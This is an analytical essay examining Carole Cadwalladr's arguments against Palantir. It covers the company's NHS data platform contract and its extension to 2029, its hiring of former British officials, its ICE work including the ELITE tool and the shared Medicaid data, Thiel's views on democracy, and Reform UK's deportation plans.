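Thiel's remarks about the NHS have made Palantir harder to defend. Carroll (2026) recalls in *MPs Tell Government to End £330m NHS Contract With Palantir* that Thiel has said the NHS "makes people sick" and should embrace "market mechanisms". Cadwalladr treats this as a reason to end the contract. As a data processor, Palantir has no say in how Britain pays for health care, so the remarks are little evidence of what the software will do. But they affect whether patients and doctors trust it, and some staff reportedly refuse to use it because of the supplier. Gill acknowledged the public's concerns but said the NHS could not buy things according to "political preference or opinion".

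### Hiring from the customer

Young, Cadwalladr and Tucker reported on 24 April that Palantir had recruited 32 British officials and other public figures since 2012. One is the Ministry of Defence's senior official on artificial intelligence, who met Palantir nine times in that job and now advises Karp. Another is NHS England's former director of AI, whom Palantir hired in 2022, the year before it won the FDP contract. Two former ministers and a former head of MI6 have been paid consultants. The reporters also identified 37 current staff who came from middle-ranking public jobs.

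The mid-ranking people Palantir hires may matter more than the famous ones. Young and colleagues cite Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, who says Palantir deliberately recruits people who have used its software and understand its biggest customers. An innocent explanation is that such people are good at the job, but the practice also means that officials choosing a supplier may know it could be their next employer.

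Transparency International UK's research director told the reporters that weak rules created an "acute risk" of former officials abusing contacts and privileged information. The investigation does not show that any of the 32 influenced a contract improperly. When MPs asked Gill about newspaper reports of other senior health figures' links to Palantir or its partners, she said that, as she understood it, none of those people had taken part in the decision to award the FDP.

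Tom Watson, a peer and former deputy leader of the Labour Party, joined Palantir in September 2026. On 29 September Cadwalladr reported, under her name alone, that he had written to the Labour MP Clive Lewis about Lewis's criticism of the company. The headline has "We're watching you" in quotation marks and says that Watson had "warned" Lewis, but the line quoted from the letter beneath it is milder: "You have made the case against the company more or less continuously." Companies often lobby their critics, but a letter from a former party colleague differs from one from a stranger, and it illustrates what a company gets by hiring a politician better than any total does.

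### Does the platform work?

Gill told MPs that by June 139 trusts were using the FDP and 170 had signed up. She credited it with helping 100,000 patients to have procedures. Bhayat said that 117 of the 134 acute hospital trusts were using it by the end of March, against a contractual target of 100, and that the NHS had used it to set up a meningitis B vaccination programme in weeks. Hennessy, who was not there to defend it, said his network's survey found that places with poor technology were benefiting.

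For its main performance claims, NHS England compared each trust before and after the platform arrived, without a control group. This is weak evidence of the platform's effect because waiting lists change for many reasons. On 6 June NHS England added a sentence to its website saying that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. The Office for Statistics Regulation welcomed this in its July statement, *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, and got NHS England to agree to put a similar warning on the main page. Good Law Project says the regulator called one of the government's figures misleading, but the July statement does not use that word.

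Hennessy gave an example of how a good result can mislead. A hospital that tidies its records will find people on the waiting list who have died, been treated elsewhere or no longer need treatment. Removing them shortens the list quickly, but the remaining patients may wait just as long. He agreed that a hospital could remove them without a federated platform.

The results are also uneven. An MP told the hearing that, according to the *Financial Times*'s analysis that day, Chelsea and Westminster hospital accounted for 84 per cent of the benefit. Another MP took the figure to mean that the hospital's own waiting list had fallen by 84 per cent. The first reading fits better with Digital Health's summary that a small number of hospitals drove the reductions.

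The best test so far is of OPTICA, the platform's tool for discharging patients who are ready to leave hospital. The Health Foundation, a charity, found no evidence of measurable improvement in discharges at the trusts using it, according to a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation. OPTICA is one of several tools, and this finding does not show that the others fail. Greater Manchester's care board says that its own system can match anything the FDP does for it and also includes GP data, although the area's hospitals do use the FDP.

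The platform is widely installed and some hospitals like it, but nobody has yet shown how much it improves care. NHS England has commissioned Imperial College London to find out, with a final report due in 2029.

### The contract now ends in 2029

The "break clause" that campaigners wanted ministers to use in February 2027 was a choice about whether to extend the contract. NHS England's *Contract explainer* sets out an initial commitment of three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice, up to March 2031. The contract would end if ministers did nothing, but they had to tell Palantir their decision by December 2026.

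Two parliamentary committees urged the government to give up the contract with Palantir. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did so in *Rewiring the state*, its report of 3 June 2026, which called Palantir's growing presence in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness". The committee said its view did not rest on ideology or on doubts about the quality of the products. The Health and Social Care Committee followed on 9 July, citing public mistrust and contested benefits. Cadwalladr wrote that both had "conducted thorough inquiries", but this overstates the work of the second, which held one hearing on the subject and set out its view in a letter.

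On 16 November, ten days after the first press reports of an extension, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would keep Palantir for two more years and then end the contract. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government wants more room for British technology, but foreign firms may bid for the replacement. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

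Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project called the announcement an "incredible government climbdown". Hegarty (2026), writing for the legal campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, said only that the contract "could" end that year and complained that ministers had given Palantir two more years.

Hegarty's caution looks sensible given the timetable. Frith said formal procurement would begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, so it would finish in January 2029 at the earliest, about two months before the contract expires. Thompson had told MPs in June that changing suppliers can take one to three years, and that officials cannot plan the move in detail until they know who has won. If the tender is delayed, ministers will have to decide late in 2028 whether to use the first of the one-year options, and they will probably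 be told again that leaving would be too disruptive.

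## Thiel's politics and her charge of "technofascism"

Cadwalladr objects to Palantir mainly because she thinks that it is "less a technology company than a political project" and that Britain is helping to pay for it. Price, privacy and dependence on a supplier matter less to her.

She developed this argument over about a year. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, Cadwalladr wrote in her newsletter that the United States had entered "technoauthoritarianism", which she defined as "tyranny + surveillance tools". She turned to Thiel a few months later, in *The dark lord of Silicon Valley* (2025), and in an interview with the American news programme Democracy Now! The stronger word came on 30 January 2026, after federal agents had killed people in Minneapolis, when Cadwalladr (2026), in *What’s happening in America is technofascism. It could happen here*, called what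 was happening "technofascism". She has never set the argument out in numbered form, but it has five steps:

1. Thiel does not believe in democracy, and sees technology as a way to change the world without winning elections.
2. Palantir puts that belief into practice.
3. In the United States, Palantir is joining up government data and helping the immigration agency ICE find people to deport.
4. Governments try such methods on the people with the fewest rights, then use them on everybody else.
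5. Britain has the same supplier, and so "it's coming here next".

The evidence is strongest on Palantir's work for ICE. It is weakest on the link between Thiel's beliefs and what the company does.

### Thiel's place in the "broligarchy"

Cadwalladr thinks the broligarchy is dangerous because its companies know an enormous amount about people, which they learned by giving them products they liked. These companies are now allied with a government that can arrest people, a combination she told Democracy Now! the world had not seen before. Russia's oligarchs were only businessmen, she said, whereas these companies are part of everyone's daily life.

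She gave Elon Musk credit, of a sort, for making the threat visible, and said the public now had to recognise it in Thiel too. She described Thiel as the strategist, a "master chess player" who spent years planning the destruction of the website Gawker. She called JD Vance, the vice-president, "a wholly owned Peter Thiel project".

Her January column came with a list of prominent people in Thiel's network. It includes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive; Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, who calls Thiel "my friend"; and James Orr, a Cambridge philosopher who is a friend of Thiel's and a mentor to Vance. Farage made Orr a senior adviser in October 2025.

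Some of these links matter a good deal. Thiel employed Vance, funded his campaign and introduced him to Trump. But the list also includes Keir Starmer, because he visited Palantir's offices in 2025 as prime minister, and Starmer and Farage are plainly not carrying out one plan. A friendship or a shared investor shows that people will listen to Thiel. To show that he directs anyone, Cadwalladr would need an example of somebody doing what he asked, and she doesn't give one, even for Vance.

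Such links are easy to overstate. In autumn 2026 Reform declared £18,000 of sponsorship from Palantir's British arm, which would have been the company's first political donation in the country. *Palantir Denies Donating to Reform UK* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 3 December that both sides denied any money had changed hands. The entries apparently concerned a conference event that Palantir had discussed sponsoring before dropping the idea.

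### What Thiel said about democracy

Cadwalladr's main evidence for Thiel's politics is one sentence from *The Education of a Libertarian*, his 2009 essay for the libertarian journal Cato Unbound: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." By freedom he largely meant freedom from taxes and government, and he complained that voters would not choose it. He was writing just after the financial crisis, when governments were bailing out banks. He traced the problem to the 1920s and wrote that the increase in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women had since turned "capitalist democracy" into an oxymoron.

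After the remark about women caused an uproar, Thiel added a note calling it absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote. He said he did not want to disenfranchise any class of people but had "little hope that voting will make things better". He also complained that the American government tortured people and imprisoned them for using mild drugs.

Cadwalladr is right that Thiel had lost faith in democracy, and his clarification hardly changes that. Her further claim that in his universe "the only humans who have rights are rich ones" has no basis in the essay. In it, he proposed escape through the internet, space travel or floating settlements at sea, and named PayPal and Facebook as attempts at it. He did not mention Palantir, which was already six years old and sold software to the kind of institution he wanted to escape.

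Her other quotation comes from Libertopia, a libertarian festival, in 2010. Thiel said that people in a small minority could never win an election, but might "unilaterally change the world" through technology, which he called an "incredible alternative to politics". Cadwalladr uses this to explain Palantir, but the passage begins "The basic idea was", so he seems to be recalling how some venture started. He probably meant PayPal, because his 2009 essay describes PayPal's founding vision as a currency free from government control.

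Reason's *Peter Thiel on Facebook, Technology, and the Higher Education Bubble* (2010) introduced an interview with Thiel at the same festival. In the version Reason (2011) printed, he was pessimistic about "merely political means" because libertarians struggle to win elections.

Thiel's use of "unilaterally" is revealing, even if he was talking about PayPal. In his 2009 note, he objected to politics because it interferes with people's lives without their consent. A technology that changes the world unilaterally does that too, and the people affected cannot vote to remove it. This is the best part of Cadwalladr's case against his ideas, and it would hold even if Palantir did not exist. Since 2010, though, Thiel has put a lot of money into elections, which suggests that he no longer thinks they are useless.

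### Is Palantir carrying out Thiel's ideas?

Thiel wanted to escape from the state, yet he helped found Palantir, which makes states more effective. Cadwalladr could answer that he dislikes voters more than power, and she may be right, but that is a guess about his motives. Even as chairman, Thiel cannot carry a shareholder vote alone. Palantir's work for ICE also began before his alliance with Trump. Morris (2017), summarising a report by The Intercept, describes a $41m contract that ICE awarded in 2014, under Barack Obama, for an investigations system.

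Karp gives a different account of what Palantir is for. Cadwalladr quotes him as saying that its mission is to support "the west and the United States of America" and, when necessary, "to scare enemies and on occasion kill them". When Palantir listed its shares in 2020, it told investors "We have chosen sides", according to *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by the campaign group AFSC. In April 2026 it published a 22-point summary of Karp's book *The Technological Republic*, according to *Manifest technofaszyzmu?* (2026), an article from the Polish news site OKO.press.

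Palantir is therefore openly ideological, as Cadwalladr says. But Karp wants a strong, well-armed state that Silicon Valley works for, which is very different from settlements at sea. Karp's politics support her view of the company better than anything Thiel said in 2009.

The fullest defence of Palantir's work is a letter of 6 March 2026 from its privacy director, Courtney Bowman, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Palantir (2026) argues that protecting security need not weaken privacy, or the reverse, and that the company does more good by working with agencies that can violate people's rights than by refusing to. Its software keeps a permanent log of what users do, which helps investigators find abuse. It can also alert an ICE officer that a court has halted someone's removal. The company says it supports "imperfect but still functioning democracies" whichever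 party is in power.

This argument is serious because ICE would deport people without Palantir, perhaps with worse records and more mistakes. But a log restrains officials only if someone reads it and is willing to punish them, and Cadwalladr fears a government in which nobody would do that.

Palantir is less neutral between policies than it sometimes suggests. Louis Mosley, its British head, told MPs that it did not "pick and choose" which government policies to support. But when Times Radio asked him about digital identity cards, he said "it isn't one for us", Prospect reported.

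### Merging US government data

In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share their data. Frenkel and Krolik (2025), in *Trump Taps Palantir to Compile Data on Americans*, reported for the *New York Times* that officials had chosen Palantir to make this possible. Government sources told them that Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had driven the choice. At least three of its members had worked at Palantir and two others at companies Thiel had funded. This is good evidence that Palantir had well-placed allies in the government, but not that Thiel planned the project.

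The reporters said the order raised the question of whether Trump "might compile a master list" of personal information. In her newsletter, Cadwalladr correctly wrote that the *New York Times* had counted 314 categories of data that DOGE was seeking to merge. But in the interview soon afterwards, she said that DOGE had taken and merged 314 databases, and that Palantir was the company "which has the data of every citizen in this country". Neither claim follows from the reporting she cited.

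In its letter, Palantir denies that it is working on a "master database" or that anyone has asked it for one. The company says each customer has a separate installation and agencies share data only under formal agreements. That may well be true, but Palantir acknowledges that ICE receives some data from other departments, and keeping the databases separate does not protect an immigrant whose address reaches ICE that way.

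### How ICE uses ELITE

In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media described a tool that Palantir was developing for ICE, called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. According to *‘ELITE’*, the tool fills a map with people whom ICE might deport, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some addresses come from the federal health department. 404 Media had internal ICE material and sworn testimony, and it later published a version of the tool's user guide.

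A deportation officer gave the testimony in a court case in Oregon. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes him calling ELITE "kind of like Google Maps". He said officers would go to an area with many people on the map rather than to a house with one pin and a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there.

Palantir says the tool is meant to find specific individuals, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, not places where many people might be living. Palantir could be describing its design honestly, but the officer was describing how he and his colleagues use the tool, which matters more to anyone who lives in the neighbourhood.

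A Palantir spokesperson has also said that ICE's use of its software "dates back to the Obama administration". This is correct but omits that Palantir began helping the branch of ICE that deports people in 2025. In an older statement, Palantir had stressed that it worked only with ICE's investigative branch.

Palantir wrote in its March letter that any data sharing between health agencies and ICE was limited and lawful. In July, New Hampshire Public Radio's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reported on court filings that showed a bigger problem with data from Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for poorer Americans. A judge had allowed officials to give ICE certain details about immigrants without legal status. In January they sent it a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and ICE passed the file to Palantir.

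Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instructions. The states suing the government asked how officials had made sure of this. The officials answered that ICE had shared the file over a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer in the chat. A later search found that half a dozen users still had copies. It is unclear whether the file ever went into ELITE.

People had given the government their addresses to get medical care, and the addresses went to a deportation agency and its contractor in breach of a court order. This is the best evidence for Cadwalladr's argument, and it emerged six months after she made it.

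### Do the methods spread, and is this fascism?

Cadwalladr told Democracy Now! that immigrants and foreign students were "just the test case". She cites China, which she says tested its surveillance on the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, before extending it to others. Extending surveillance in this way is technically plausible because data integration works equally well on any list of names. One of the Medicaid files was supposed to cover refugees in Minnesota but included US citizens. That was carelessness and doesn't show that the government had started to target citizens.

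Cadwalladr bases her claim of deliberate targeting on a video in which an ICE officer films a protester and says, "We have a nice little database." The officer says nothing that connects the database with Palantir, but she writes in her column that Palantir is instrumental in labelling protesters "domestic terrorists". The company says it is not involved in any such database and does not know of one, and she has no evidence to the contrary.

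Cadwalladr defines technofascism as fascism with better tools, so her charge depends on judging Trump's government to be fascist. Her column appeals to "some of the most eminent historians of authoritarianism" without naming any, and historians have disagreed on the question. In January 2021 Richard Evans argued in the *New Statesman* that Trump was not a fascist, while Robert Paxton, who had long resisted the word, accepted it after the attack on the Capitol. Both were writing before Trump's second term.

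Other writers now apply the word to the technology industry itself. Scholars used it to describe Palantir's 22 points in April 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'One of The Scariest Things I Have Seen'* (2026). In *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Durán, who wrote a bestselling book on "Silicon Valley fascism". The theorist Alberto Toscano, in *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (2026), observes that critics commonly point to the extreme opinions of technology billionaires, including Thiel. He asks a somewhat different question, whether a new pattern of capitalist power is forming around their companies. That question suits the evidence on Palantir better, because the company's contracts are much easier to establish than its founders' intentions.

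"Technofascism" is useful as a warning that surveillance makes repression easier. It is harder to defend as a description of the United States while judges can still stop the government from sharing data, as the judge in the Medicaid case did for a time in May 2026. But officials' failure to obey his earlier order weakens that objection.

### Her view of AI

Cadwalladr called AI "an inherently anti-democratic project" in *The dark lord of Silicon Valley*, after Trump took a group of technology executives, including Karp and OpenAI's Sam Altman, to meet the Saudi crown prince. She argued that the industry is tying itself to an autocrat because American companies need energy and capital, while Saudi Arabia needs chips and American technology. This shows that autocrats are helping to pay for AI, but not that AI is undemocratic by nature, since a democracy could in principle build or regulate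 it differently.

Thiel, like Cadwalladr, associates AI with concentrated power, though they disagree about who is likely to abuse it. In a talk to a technology conference, later released as Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he said that "Communist China loves AI" and suggested that Silicon Valley liked AI too much because it suited a centralising, left-wing outlook.

Her more specific fear is that merged government data would let a private company's AI make "opaque, unaccountable life-and-death decisions". She worries about who controls such a system and does not discuss whether AI might escape control. The nearest documented example is the confidence score that ELITE gives to addresses. Officers still decide where to go, but the score influences them, and a person whose old address gets a high score has no obvious way to challenge it. Palantir says it does not use customers' data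 for its own purposes, and Cadwalladr offers no evidence that the data has improved its AI.

### Could Britain be next?

Cadwalladr writes that Britain already has a "more sophisticated and complete" Palantir surveillance structure than the United States, but no one has shown that it does. Palantir works for the NHS, the armed forces and some police forces under separate contracts, and nobody has produced evidence that their data is joined. In May 2026 the company had no contract with the Home Office for immigration enforcement, although it was reportedly in talks about helping the border service with small boats.

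She sees a change of government as the danger. Reform UK wants to deport 288,000 people a year on five flights a day, or about 158 people per flight. A new "UK Deportation Command" would find them by combining data from the police, the NHS, the tax authority and banks. Takver (2026) sets out the plan in *Nigel Farage wants to build a British ICE* and quotes Mosley's March interview with the *Observer*. He indicated that Palantir would help a Reform government use NHS data for deportations if it had a "clear public mandate", and accepted that respecting democratic decisions would mean "delivering some very controversial things".

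According to LBC, Palantir has also said that it has "no intention of and no means of" using NHS data in this way, which would be "illegal and in breach of contract". The two statements are compatible, because Palantir will not do it under the present law and contract, but a government that changed both could expect its cooperation.

Companies can choose whether to take part in Reform's plan. *Zia Yusuf furiously threatens Serco* (Barber, 2026) reported that Serco, a large government contractor, appeared to rule it out. The title also suggests that refusing might have consequences, since Yusuf is Reform's home affairs spokesman.

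Campaigners and Labour disagree about how much protection the law offers. Campaigners told Takver that Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act lets ministers change the rules by statutory instrument, a kind of order that Parliament can reject but not amend. The Commons last rejected one in the 1970s. Labour replied that anyone using data still needs a lawful basis and that changing the rules would require new legislation.

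Takver also points out that Reform's plan relies on "powers granted by the new legislation" and takes this to mean Labour's act. In a document about what a Reform government would do, the phrase more naturally means a law that Reform would pass. If so, repealing Labour's act would not be enough, because a party with a Commons majority could pass its own.

Removing Palantir would not be enough either. Its NHS contract is due to end in about March 2029, and the next general election could be as late as that August, so Reform might come to power after Palantir had left. The hospitals' data would still be on a platform run by another company, and a Reform government could order that company to share it.
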